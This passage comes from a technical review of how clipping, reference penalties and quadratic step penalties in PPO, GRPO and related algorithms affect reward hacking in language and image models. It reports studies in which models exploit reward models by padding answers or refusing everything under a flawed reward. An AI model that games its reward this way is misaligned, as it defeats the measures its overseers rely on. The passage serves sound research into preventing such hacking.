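The equation for *p* leaves out clipping. Rad and colleagues show that adding it does not change the main term when the learning rate is small, because every ratio is then close to 1. In the earlier example with one hack among eight responses, a step of size 1 raised the hack's probability from 12.5% to about 22%, a ratio of 1.73. A step a tenth as large raises it to 13.2%, a ratio of 1.06, well inside the usual clipping range. Many small steps on fresh batches can move the policy just as far without ever triggering clipping. Weighting samples by their ratios changes the average update only by an amount proportional to *η*², while the main term is proportional to *η*.

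A reference penalty adds a term that remains however small the steps are:

$$-\beta\, p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty and *p*_ref is the share of bad responses in the reference model. The penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad response back towards their reference value, and the expression in brackets grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The policy therefore settles at a point in between, where the penalty balances the reward. With the same two verifiers, *ηC* = 0.01 and a reference model that writes 50% bad responses, the long-run shares are:

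| Penalty strength *β* | Bad responses, informative verifier | Bad responses, misleading verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 15% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 53% |

Even a weak penalty keeps bad responses from taking over completely, but with a misleading verifier their share still ends up higher than it started. The stronger penalty prevents most of the damage from the misleading verifier, but also most of the improvement from the informative one.

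The exact percentages depend on a simplified penalty that compares only the total shares of good and bad responses. The contrast with clipping depends less on this simplification. In ordinary training, the learning rate multiplies the gradients of both the reward and the penalty, so smaller steps don't change where the two balance. Clipping has no such balance point because its reference moves with the policy.

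### When limits on the update still matter

The result about clipping assumes that the learning rate is much smaller than *ε* and that every update uses fresh responses from the current policy. The equations describe the average update and ignore the random variation that comes from sampling only a few responses. They also assume that all good types have one average advantage and all bad types another, and that each type has its own adjustable score in the softmax, whereas in a language model all the types share weights.

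These assumptions often don't hold in real training. When a program makes several updates on one batch, clipping can take effect even if each step is small. If clipping cut the speed of training to a third, 59% of responses would be bad after 1,000 updates with the misleading verifier, instead of 74%. With the informative verifier, 30% would be bad instead of 11%. For a fixed training length, a limit on each update can therefore reduce the damage from a bad verifier, but it also slows improvement with a good one.

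Random sampling can also lead to hacking. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the random part of an update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the square root of the number of responses per prompt. If that number is small and the step is large, one hack sampled by chance could make honest responses so rare that the policy seldom samples them again. Limiting the size of each update makes this less likely.

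Clipping can affect the outcome most when *J* is close to zero, for instance when hacks and correct answers both always pass. The main term is then almost zero, and smaller effects can determine which kind of response becomes more common. One is the loss of entropy that Chen and colleagues found, although their bounds on clipping's contribution also shrink to zero with the step size. Another is the tighter absolute limit on rare tokens, which would favour whichever kind of response begins with the more familiar wording.

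## What happens to hacking when clipping is tightened, broken or removed?

Few experiments have both varied clipping and measured reward hacking. Two found less hacking with stronger clipping. One used a chat model and found a small effect, and the other used image generators but also changed other parts of the training. Other studies removed clipping without measuring hacking, or compared whole algorithms that differ in several ways.

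### A tighter clipping range

*ODIN* (2024) used Vicuna-7B, a chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. The researchers trained a reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons, then ran PPO with 702 updates per run. They tried *ε* values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 with three learning rates, four strengths of reference penalty, three reward-clipping settings (including none) and three batch sizes. The full grid has 324 combinations, but they did not finish every run with the weakest penalty. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's. The win score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a policy that won as often as it lost scored 50.

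The researchers treated longer answers as the sign of hacking and compared the best win score at each average length. Without reward clipping, a tighter clipping range (smaller *ε*) raised that score by about 2.5 points. If the tighter range had only slowed training, the policies would have written shorter answers but scored the same at any given length. The result therefore suggests that tighter clipping also changed what the policies learned.

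However, 2.5 points is not much. If half of the 300 comparisons had a clear winner, split about evenly, the standard error of a single policy's win score would be about 4 points. Using many policies averages out some of this noise, but taking the best score at each length tends to pick lucky results. When the researchers added reward clipping, the pattern no longer held, and values of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2.

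The results for batch size also make it harder to credit clipping. With 32 responses per batch, the program made only one update, so clipping had no effect. With 256, it made eight updates, seven of them off-policy. The researchers had expected off-policy data to reduce hacking, because an older policy is less likely to have learned a hack. Instead, more off-policy data made long answers more likely. Near Vicuna's original length, the off-policy runs also had lower win scores than the runs with one update per batch. Tighter clipping may only have undone some of the harm from off-policy updates.

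Repairing the reward model worked better than any of this tuning. The researchers gave it two outputs, trained one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and used only the second as the reward. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on this reward beat the best of the tuned PPO runs, even though the tuning had included reward clipping and an explicit length penalty. The repair was incomplete, because when the preferred response was the shorter one, the new reward model scored it higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% but still below chance.

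### Image models in which clipping failed

The strongest evidence that clipping can reduce hacking comes from image generation. *GRPO-Guard* studied flow-matching models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over a series of steps. During reinforcement learning, the model draws the result of each step from a normal distribution centred on its prediction. The probability ratio applies to that draw instead of to a token. Let *m* be the distance that the prediction has moved since the old policy, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The logarithm of the ratio is then

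$$\ln r = -\frac{m^2}{2} - m z$$

where *z* is a standard normal variable. The first term is always negative, so most ratios fall below 1. If *m* is 0.1, 48% of ratios still exceed 1. If *m* is 2, only 16% do, and if *m* is 4, about 2% do. An image with a positive advantage then rarely reaches the upper clipping limit, however strongly training has reinforced it.

*GRPO-Guard* presents this shift as a difference between image models and language models. The average log ratio is negative in language models too, where it equals minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one. But the distribution at a single token usually changes so little within a batch that the shift is negligible compared with the spread of the ratios. The same failure is therefore unlikely in ordinary language-model training.

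The researchers measured the ratios under Flow-GRPO, an existing method that applies GRPO to these models. No ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, but many fell below the lower limit at the last step. Clipping sometimes stopped the policy from moving further away from low-scoring images, but never from moving further towards high-scoring ones.

Their repair adds *m*²/2 back to the log ratio so that its average is zero, and rescales the log ratio so that its spread is similar at every step. It also reweights the gradients, because some steps had been contributing about 20 times as much as others. After the repair, the largest gradient was about 2.5 times the smallest.

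Tests of the full method used two image generators and three proxy rewards: the accuracy of text drawn in the image, GenEval (a rule-based check of objects, colours and positions) and PickScore (a model of human preferences). The gold score averaged the scores of three other image-quality models, scaled so that the original generator scored 1. The runs used no reference penalty.

| Image model | Proxy reward | Final proxy, standard method | Final proxy, repaired | Gold score, standard method | Gold score, repaired |
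|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev | Text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two runs in each row ran for the same number of steps and reached almost the same proxy reward, so the repaired method's higher gold score did not come from learning less. The repaired method did not stop hacking entirely, as SD3.5-M's gold score still fell by 11% during training on GenEval. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model itself.

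The table does not show how much of the improvement came from clipping, because the repaired runs also had reweighted gradients and a lower learning rate, one third of the standard value for SD3.5-M and two thirds for Flux. Their clipping range was also much narrower, usually 0.000002 instead of 0.0001, partly because the repair changes the scale of the ratio.

Another experiment added the parts one at a time, using SD3.5-M and the reward for text accuracy. Centring the ratios alone considerably reduced the fall in the gold score. Equalizing their spread reduced it further, but slightly slowed the rise in proxy reward because clipping now applied to more of the high-advantage images. Reweighting the gradients then made the proxy reward rise a little faster and also protected the gold score. A different reweighting scheme, taken from an earlier method and used without the ratio repair, sped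 up training but caused overoptimization much sooner. The ratio repair therefore seems to account for a large part of the benefit, while the effect of reweighting depends on which steps it weights most heavily.

Even this experiment does not fully isolate the effect of clipping. The policy's gradient is computed from the ratio, so centring or rescaling the ratio also changes how much each step contributes to the update. A run with repaired ratios and no clipping would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

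### Training without clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping from PPO while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as a helpful and harmless assistant. The reward did not fall, and if anything rose slightly. In all their PPO experiments, clipping had been active less than 5% of the time in an average batch. They made only two updates per batch and started from a fine-tuned model that was already confident about most tokens. After the first token of a response, it gave about 60% of the probability to its top choice and more than 90% to its top 16. They argue that large, destabilizing updates are much less likely in this setting than with the randomly initialized networks PPO was designed for.

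Chen and colleagues report even lower clipping rates, usually less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training and never more than 0.2% in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clipping may still matter at these rates, because Qi and colleagues traced most of the instability in the DPPO experiments to at most 0.5% of updates.

The experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues shows that PPO can raise the reward without clipping, but it provides little evidence about hacking because they tracked the same score the policy was trained to maximize. They state that they did not study overoptimization. They also kept a reference penalty throughout, which may have limited any damage.

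GPT-4 judged the final policies by comparing their answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. With the Llama model, PPO's answers won 32.0% of the time, while those from a plain policy gradient without clipping won 52.3%. Clipping was not the only difference, because the plain version also estimated advantages differently. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain version, so the PPO run may have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to clipping.

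Removing clipping can make training unstable. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, without clipping and with rewards decided by coin flips. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. This was not reward hacking, because a random reward offers nothing to exploit.

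### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO with the same faulty reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three algorithms on models that answer questions about images. They used a deliberately bad reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for long responses. The reward did not depend on whether a request was dangerous, so the best strategy was to refuse everything. A much larger model judged which responses to 500 test prompts were hacks.

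| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

Clipping may not deserve the credit, even though GRPO and DAPO use it and RLOO in its basic form does not. Yao and colleagues argue that DAPO's separate upper and lower limits protect larger models, which can keep their responses varied under clipping. But the settings they list for DAPO include a single clipping range of 0.2, the usual value for GRPO, and omit the higher upper limit that distinguishes DAPO's clipping. The only other setting they list is a different loss, which in the original version of DAPO gives every token equal weight instead of every response.

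The paper lists two changes from GRPO to RLOO. RLOO uses a different advantage formula, and it includes the reference penalty in the reward instead of as a separate term in the loss. Everything else was the same, so RLOO presumably used clipping too. The paper attributes GRPO's lower hacking rate to its advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation and so reduces the effect of extreme rewards.

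A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the exact refusal and scores 5, while the other seven score −1. The refusal's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO's formula and 6 under RLOO's. If four responses contain the refusal, each gets an advantage of 1 under GRPO and 3.43 under RLOO. Common optimizers rescale gradients, which cancels some of this difference, but the balance between the reward and the reference penalty still changes. In the evenly split group, refusals score 2 points higher than the other responses after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and 6 points higher in the raw reward that RLOO uses. A penalty with the same coefficient therefore has about a third of the weight in RLOO, ignoring any difference in how the two methods sum the penalty over tokens.

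Another possible explanation is that GRPO was at an earlier stage of the same collapse. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RLOO's reward rose fastest, then DAPO's, then GRPO's, and all the runs lasted two passes through the training data. Under the judge's instructions, not every refusal counts as a hack, so even a policy that refused everything would probably score below 100%. RLOO's rate stayed at 67–68% across model sizes, which could mean that its policies had already collapsed at every size. The smallest DAPO model reached almost the same rate.

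### Does clipping create a learning signal?

Random rewards make the effect of clipping easier to isolate. If a coin flip decides each reward, any consistent change in the model must come from the algorithm. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way still raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often did not improve.

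The paper's explanation is that GRPO amplifies behaviour a model already strongly prefers. Qwen's mathematics models often wrote solutions in the style of Python code, without running the code, and random rewards made them do so more often. Solutions in this style were more likely to be correct, so accuracy rose even though the models had learned no new mathematics.

The suspected source of this bias is clipping's upper limit, which restricts rare tokens more tightly than common ones. The Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects the result to DAPO's argument that the upper limit makes it hard for a policy to explore.

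The size of the gain is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from prompting the original model better. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen's mathematics models had already been trained on much of MATH-500. If so, random rewards might have brought out memorized solutions.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that PPO and GRPO with random rewards could make a model's reasoning considerably better or worse. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice problem with no language model, so memorized answers could not affect the result. GRPO still favoured choices that had been more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. This supports the idea that the algorithm itself is biased, but GRPO differs from REINFORCE in more than clipping.

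To test the role of clipping, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with coin-flip rewards and no reference penalty, both with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which suggests that clipping did not cause the gains.

They also calculated that in this setup, the average size of clipping's correction to the objective was at most about one seventeenth of the unclipped part. They conclude from this that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. This argument is weaker than the experiment, because with random rewards the unclipped part is noise that tends to cancel out. A bias that always points the same way grows in proportion to the number of updates, while noise grows only with the square root of that number. Even a bias one seventeenth as large as the noise would match it after about 290 updates.

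Their own explanation for the gains is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If *n* of *G* responses are correct, they calculate that the correct responses lose an average total advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

compared with accurate rewards. (This uses advantages before division by the standard deviation.) With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the formula also gives the entire advantage that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards. On average, random rewards therefore give them no advantage at all. This can explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it rises, so the cause of the gains remains unclear.

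The dispute matters for reward hacking because a push towards familiar behaviour does not depend on whether that behaviour is good. Qwen's habit of writing in code happened to accompany correct answers, but if a model's habit were a hack, the same push would make the hack more common.

### How the two limits affect entropy

Clipping has a clearer effect on entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the lower limit keeps responses varied, while the upper limit makes them more predictable.

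Language models are usually very confident about the next token, so the tokens that leave the clipping range are mostly rare ones. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01. If an update lowers the common token to 0.986 and raises the rare one to 0.014, the common token's ratio barely changes, but the rare token's ratio becomes 1.4. The upper limit then blocks any further push to make the rare token more likely. If the update instead lowers the rare token to 0.006, its ratio becomes 0.6, and the lower limit blocks any further push to make it less likely.

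With random rewards, the effect of the reward itself averages out to a first approximation, which leaves only the effect of clipping. For a simplified form of training, Park and colleagues derived the change in entropy *H* at one position:

$$\Delta H \approx c\left[\,p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) - p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)\,\right]$$

Here *c* is a positive constant, and *p*_low and *p*_high are the total probabilities of tokens below the lower limit and above the upper limit. *S* is the average surprisal (minus the logarithm of a token's probability) of those tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal over all tokens, so both brackets are positive when the tokens outside the range are rarer than average.

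In the example, the upper limit has the larger effect because a token that has risen carries more probability than one that has fallen. The upper limit's term is about 0.059 when the rare token has risen to 0.014, and the lower limit's term is about 0.030 when it has fallen to 0.006. This fits Park and colleagues' results with random rewards and both limits set 0.2 away from 1, where the upper limit dominated and entropy fell. This happened in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, although earlier work had found improvements in accuracy mainly in Qwen.

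The result depends on the model's confidence. As Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, the share of positions where one token had a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 78% to 92%. When they started from a model with freshly initialized weights, whose choices were close to uniform, clipping under random rewards had no consistent effect on entropy.

A well-controlled test also compared the clipping limits using accurate rewards and an ordinary optimizer. After one shared update, each run started from the same model, optimizer state and data, and made a second update with neither limit, only the lower, only the upper, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Since nothing else differed, clipping must have caused these changes. They are small, but training repeats such updates many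 times.

This mostly agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that clipping lowers entropy when rewards are random. In their runs without clipping, entropy rose. Their theory includes a second-order effect that Park and colleagues leave out, and it predicts this rise when the policy is already confident. When there are only two tokens to choose from, entropy should rise without clipping if the likelier token has a probability above 0.824, and fall otherwise.

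With accurate rewards, entropy affected how many different problems a model could solve. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics three times in each condition and gave it 32 attempts at every test problem:

| Clipping | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Lower limit only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Upper limit only | 50.2% | 35.6% |

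Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once, but its average accuracy stayed about the same. Removing the lower limit seemed to make both worse, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

None of these entropy experiments used a reward that the policy could exploit. Yao and colleagues point out that with such a reward, more exploration can lead to better hacks instead of better answers. The lower limit might help later, once a hack is common. Honest responses are then rare and have negative advantages, and the lower limit slows their disappearance.

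## What happens when a smooth penalty on the update replaces clipping?

Clipping doesn't change a token's gradient until its ratio crosses a boundary, then sets the gradient to zero. A *step penalty* subtracts a term that grows with the distance between the current policy and the old one, so the pull towards the old policy strengthens gradually. Most researchers who have replaced clipping with such a penalty wanted more stable training. In one experiment, a chat model trained with a step penalty padded its answers less, but slower training might explain this.

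### KL penalties in the first PPO experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested two penalties on the update in the paper that introduced clipping. The first subtracted a fixed multiple *β* of the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one from the objective. TRPO had used a hard limit instead because a single value of *β* rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. The second penalty therefore adjusted *β* after each batch to keep the divergence near a target. It halved *β* when the divergence was below two thirds of the target and doubled it when the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target.

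| Method | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | *ε* = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | *β* = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Neither | | −0.39 |

Each score averages 21 runs, three on each of the seven simulated robotics tasks. The best clipping setting beat the best penalty setting, but clipping with *ε* = 0.3 did worse than four of the seven penalty settings. Every clipping and penalty setting scored far higher than training with neither.

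Clipping has since become standard, partly because of its reputation for being easy to tune. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models, repeats this view and adds that a KL penalty may suppress exploration. The 2017 scores don't clearly support the point about tuning. The score stayed between 0.69 and 0.72 when the fixed penalty was raised from 1 to 10, but varied between 0.70 and 0.82 when *ε* was tripled. These scores come from small networks on simple tasks, and they concern stability rather than reward hacking.

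### A step penalty sets the speed, not the destination

Suppose an optimizer could find the exact policy that maximizes the average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one. It would multiply the probability of each response by *e* to the power of its reward divided by *β*, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The next update would start from the result, so the factors would accumulate. After *t* updates, the probability of response *y* would be

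$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,t\, r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward, not the probability ratio. However strong the penalty, the exponent keeps growing for as long as training lasts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that these updates converge to a policy that maximizes the reward, whatever the step size.

Suppose a hack scores 1, honest answers score 0, and hacks make up 1% of a policy's responses at the start. With *β* = 2, they make up 60% after 10 updates and 99.6% after 20. A penalty ten times as strong only delays these figures to 100 and 200 updates. A reference penalty with *β* = 2 would hold hacks at 1.6% of responses indefinitely.

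The theorem also implies that responses tied for the highest reward keep the proportions they had in the starting policy, so if correct answers and hacks both earned the top score, neither would displace the other. Real training doesn't follow the theorem exactly, because it takes approximate steps with weights that all responses share. In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, hacks displaced correct answers that earned the same reward.

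### A quadratic penalty with the same target as clipping

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, proposed the penalty that later work on language models adopted. They began with the aim behind clipping, which is to make *rA* as large as possible while keeping the probability ratio *r* within *ε* of 1. For a positive advantage, the best ratio is 1 + *ε*, and for a negative one it is 1 − *ε*. They looked for a smooth function with its maximum at the same points and chose

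$$f(r) = rA - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(r-1)^2$$

Its slope is

$$\frac{df}{dr} = A - \frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}(r-1)$$

which is zero exactly at 1 + *ε* or 1 − *ε*, depending on the sign of *A*. The factor |*A*| makes the target the same for every token. A large advantage pushes a token harder but not further. With an advantage of 1 and *ε* = 0.2, the slopes are:

| Ratio | Clipping | Simple Policy Optimization |
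|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

At a ratio of 1.3, clipping stops pushing the token's probability up, while Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) pushes it back down. This counters updates for other samples, which can carry a clipped ratio far beyond its limit. But SPO also weakens the update well inside the clipping range, halving it at a ratio of 1.1.

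Suppose an optimizer moves the ratio directly in very small steps. By the time the clipped objective has taken the ratio to 1.2, SPO has taken it only to about 1.13. With SPO, the token that started at a probability of 0.01 in the earlier example would still pass 0.38, but after 31 batches instead of 20. The difference is less for smaller updates, because SPO reduces the gradient for a token with a ratio of 1.02 by only a tenth. If a program makes only one update per batch, the two methods are identical.

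Like clipping, SPO also misses changes among tokens that the old policy didn't sample, which a penalty on the full KL divergence would register.

Xie and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots and Atari games. SPO had the best result on nearly every summary measure across six robotics tasks with ten random seeds each, ahead of clipping, PPO's KL penalty and the reversed slope proposed by Wang and colleagues. They then varied the depth of the policy network, using five seeds. PPO scored higher on three of the six tasks when the network had three layers, but SPO scored higher on all six when it had seven, mostly because PPO's performance collapsed.

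The ratios help explain this difference. In each run with seven layers, the largest average distance of the ratios from 1 in any batch was between 113 and 4,019 for PPO but never above 0.20 for SPO. On the three tasks that PPO won with the shallow network, this figure was at most 0.23 for PPO and about 0.1 or less for SPO. SPO therefore helped most where clipping had failed to control the update, and its tighter control of the ratios may have reduced performance where clipping was working. As in the 2017 experiments, the policies were learning from the true reward.

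### Penalties on variance and on absolute probability

Two papers from 2026 adapted the idea to language models in other ways. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* introduced R²VPO, whose penalty, *λ*(*r* − 1)², omits the factor |*A*|. For small updates, the KL divergence in either direction is about half the variance of the ratio, so this penalty approximates a KL penalty.

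Without |*A*| in the penalty, a token's target ratio depends on the size of its advantage. The target is 1 + *A*/(2*λ*), where the slope reaches zero. The paper uses *λ* = 0.04, which puts the target at 13.5 for an advantage of 1 and at about 34 for the single hack in a group of eight, which had an advantage of 2.65. Both are much looser than the usual limit of 1.2.

The experiments measured accuracy on competition mathematics, with automatic checks as the reward. When R²VPO discarded each batch after one update, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 29.2% for GRPO. A small difference is expected here, because the penalty has no effect while every ratio is 1. When R²VPO also reused responses from the last four iterations, the average rose to 34.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, reuse lowered the average from 57.6% to 56.3%.

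The other paper, by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, starts from a problem with rare tokens. Averaged over the tokens that the old policy might sample, SPO's penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_a |A(a)|\, \frac{\big(\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

Because the penalty is divided by the old probability, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.011 incurs 500 times the penalty of raising it from 0.5 to 0.51, if the advantages are equal. A single token can also dominate an update. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its ratio is 10, and with *ε* = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, SPO's slope is −44. In one of the models studied, tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of all sampled tokens.

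Divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO) multiplies SPO's penalty by the token's old probability. The penalty then depends on the absolute change in probability, as in the DPPO mask, and the target is a rise or fall of *δ*. With *δ* = 0.15, the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.01 would keep 94% of its original push. A rare hack could therefore spread faster under DRPO than under SPO, as it could under DPPO.

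Yao and colleagues trained four models, two of them mixture-of-experts models, on mathematics with rule-based rewards. DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings. GRPO and SPO were often unstable, especially at low numerical precision. An ordinary KL step penalty, like the one from 2017, did worse than DRPO in every setting. Its KL divergence had to be estimated from sampled tokens. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the penalty's gradient points the same way as the reward's, so the penalty restrains the policy only through the other samples.

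This paper lists a puzzling threshold of 12.5 for both SPO and DRPO. For SPO, this would allow a ratio of 13.5, and the penalty would be as strong as R²VPO's when the advantage is 1. For DRPO, a token could never reach the threshold, since no probability can change by more than 1. The penalty would only scale each gradient by a factor between 0.92 and 1.08 and could never reverse it, although the paper attributes most of DRPO's benefit to corrections outside the trust region. Perhaps a very weak penalty was enough, or perhaps the listed number isn't the threshold in the formula. Either way, the poor results for SPO may not apply to the usual *ε* of 0.2.

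Neither paper measured reward hacking. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) claims to reduce hacking in image generators trained on several rewards at once, but it uses a mask instead of a smooth penalty. Smooth penalties are also used outside such comparisons. According to Yao and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 models with a penalty on the squared logarithm of the ratio.

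### A chat model trained four ways

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reward hacking. Clipping-free policy optimization (CFPO) applies SPO's quadratic penalty to language models with a one-line code change. Çağatan and colleagues argue that clipping contributes to reward hacking because the policy can maximize the advantage without restraint inside the clipping range.

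The experiments started from Llama-3-8B, already fine-tuned on example answers, and trained it against a reward model of the same family. Both models came from OpenRLHF, an open-source training toolkit. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and all runs used the leave-one-out advantage. The baseline, which the paper calls RLOO, used clipping, unlike the basic form of that algorithm. The listed batch sizes imply at least eight updates per batch, so the choice between clipping and the penalty could matter.

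Çağatan and colleagues ran both methods with and without a reference penalty. GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The capability average covers six tests, including school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

| Limit on the update | Reference penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | IFEval | Capability average |
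|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 5.22% | 3.52% | 59.59% | 60.3% |
| Clipping | Yes | 7.25% | 18.17% | 47.00% | 53.1% |
| Clipping | No | 8.15% | 16.39% | 44.12% | 50.5% |
| Quadratic penalty | Yes | 11.26% | 17.08% | 55.64% | 57.7% |
| Quadratic penalty | No | 11.55% | 16.08% | 54.20% | 57.2% |

All four trained models had similar raw win rates. With 805 instructions, each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences could easily be noise. After the correction for length, the quadratic penalty was ahead by 4.0 points with the reference penalty and by 3.4 points without it.

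The training curves fit this pattern. Average response length rose with the reward under clipping but stayed stable under the quadratic penalty. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the policies trained with clipping had learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers.

However, CFPO doesn't seem to have eliminated this hack. Its raw win rates were still 4.5 to 5.8 points above its length-controlled ones, compared with 8.2 to 10.9 points for clipping. The starting model's raw rate was below its length-controlled rate, which suggests that its answers were shorter than the AlpacaEval baseline's. The change from below to above suggests that CFPO's answers to these instructions also became longer, though less so than the clipped policies' answers. The length correction is less reliable for a policy that makes nearly every answer long, as the clipped policies may have done.

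IFEval is useful here because its score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Clipping lowered the score by 13 to 15 points, while CFPO lowered it by only 4 to 5. Padding may have directly caused some of the clipped policies' failures, for example when an instruction limited the length, but the paper doesn't break down the errors.

Clipping also reduced the average capability score by 12% to 16% relative to the starting model, while CFPO reduced it by 4% to 5%. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, scores fell from 71.9% to about 54% with clipping, which is close to guessing, and to about 61% with CFPO. These losses show that the clipped policies had changed more in unwanted ways, though they aren't reward hacking in themselves, since the reward model wasn't scoring these tests.

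The methods scored similarly under other judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the clipped models scored 21.8 with the reference penalty and 22.1 without it, while the CFPO models scored 20.1 and 22.5. Scores on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, ranged from 7.86 to 8.04 out of 10, barely above the starting model's 7.84.

### What removing the reference penalty shows

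Removing the reference penalty hardly changed the win rates. With clipping, the length-controlled rate rose by 0.9 points and the raw rate fell by 1.8. With the quadratic penalty, the length-controlled rate rose by 0.3 points and the raw rate fell by 1.0. If the reference penalty had been limiting padding, removing it should have lowered the length-controlled rate.

This is weak evidence about reference penalties in general, because the coefficient was only 0.0001. At that strength, a response that had moved 100 nats from the reference model would lose 0.01 points of reward, so the penalty could hardly have restrained either method.

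Çağatan and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which are the usual check on chance variation. But if the reference penalty did almost nothing, the two runs of each method were close to being repeats, so comparing them gives a rough check. The length-controlled rates within each pair differ by less than a point, while every CFPO run is at least 3.1 points ahead of every clipped run. On IFEval, the methods differ by at least 7.2 points, and runs of the same method differ by at most 2.9. Two runs per method are too few for a firm estimate, but chance is not the most likely explanation for the gaps between methods.

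The lack of tuning is a greater concern. All the runs used the toolkit's default settings, including a learning rate of 0.0000005, and differed only in the objective. This keeps the comparison simple, but a learning rate that suits one objective may be too high or too low for the other. A lower learning rate might have helped the clipped runs as much as the quadratic penalty did.

### Reusing each batch up to 16 times

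The paper's larger set of experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. It included 80 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without a reference penalty. In 48 of these runs, GRPO or CFPO made 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch of responses. More passes make the later updates more off-policy, which tests how well each method controls the policy.

These are the final accuracies on MATH-500. "Base" models had no earlier training to follow instructions, and "instruct" models did:

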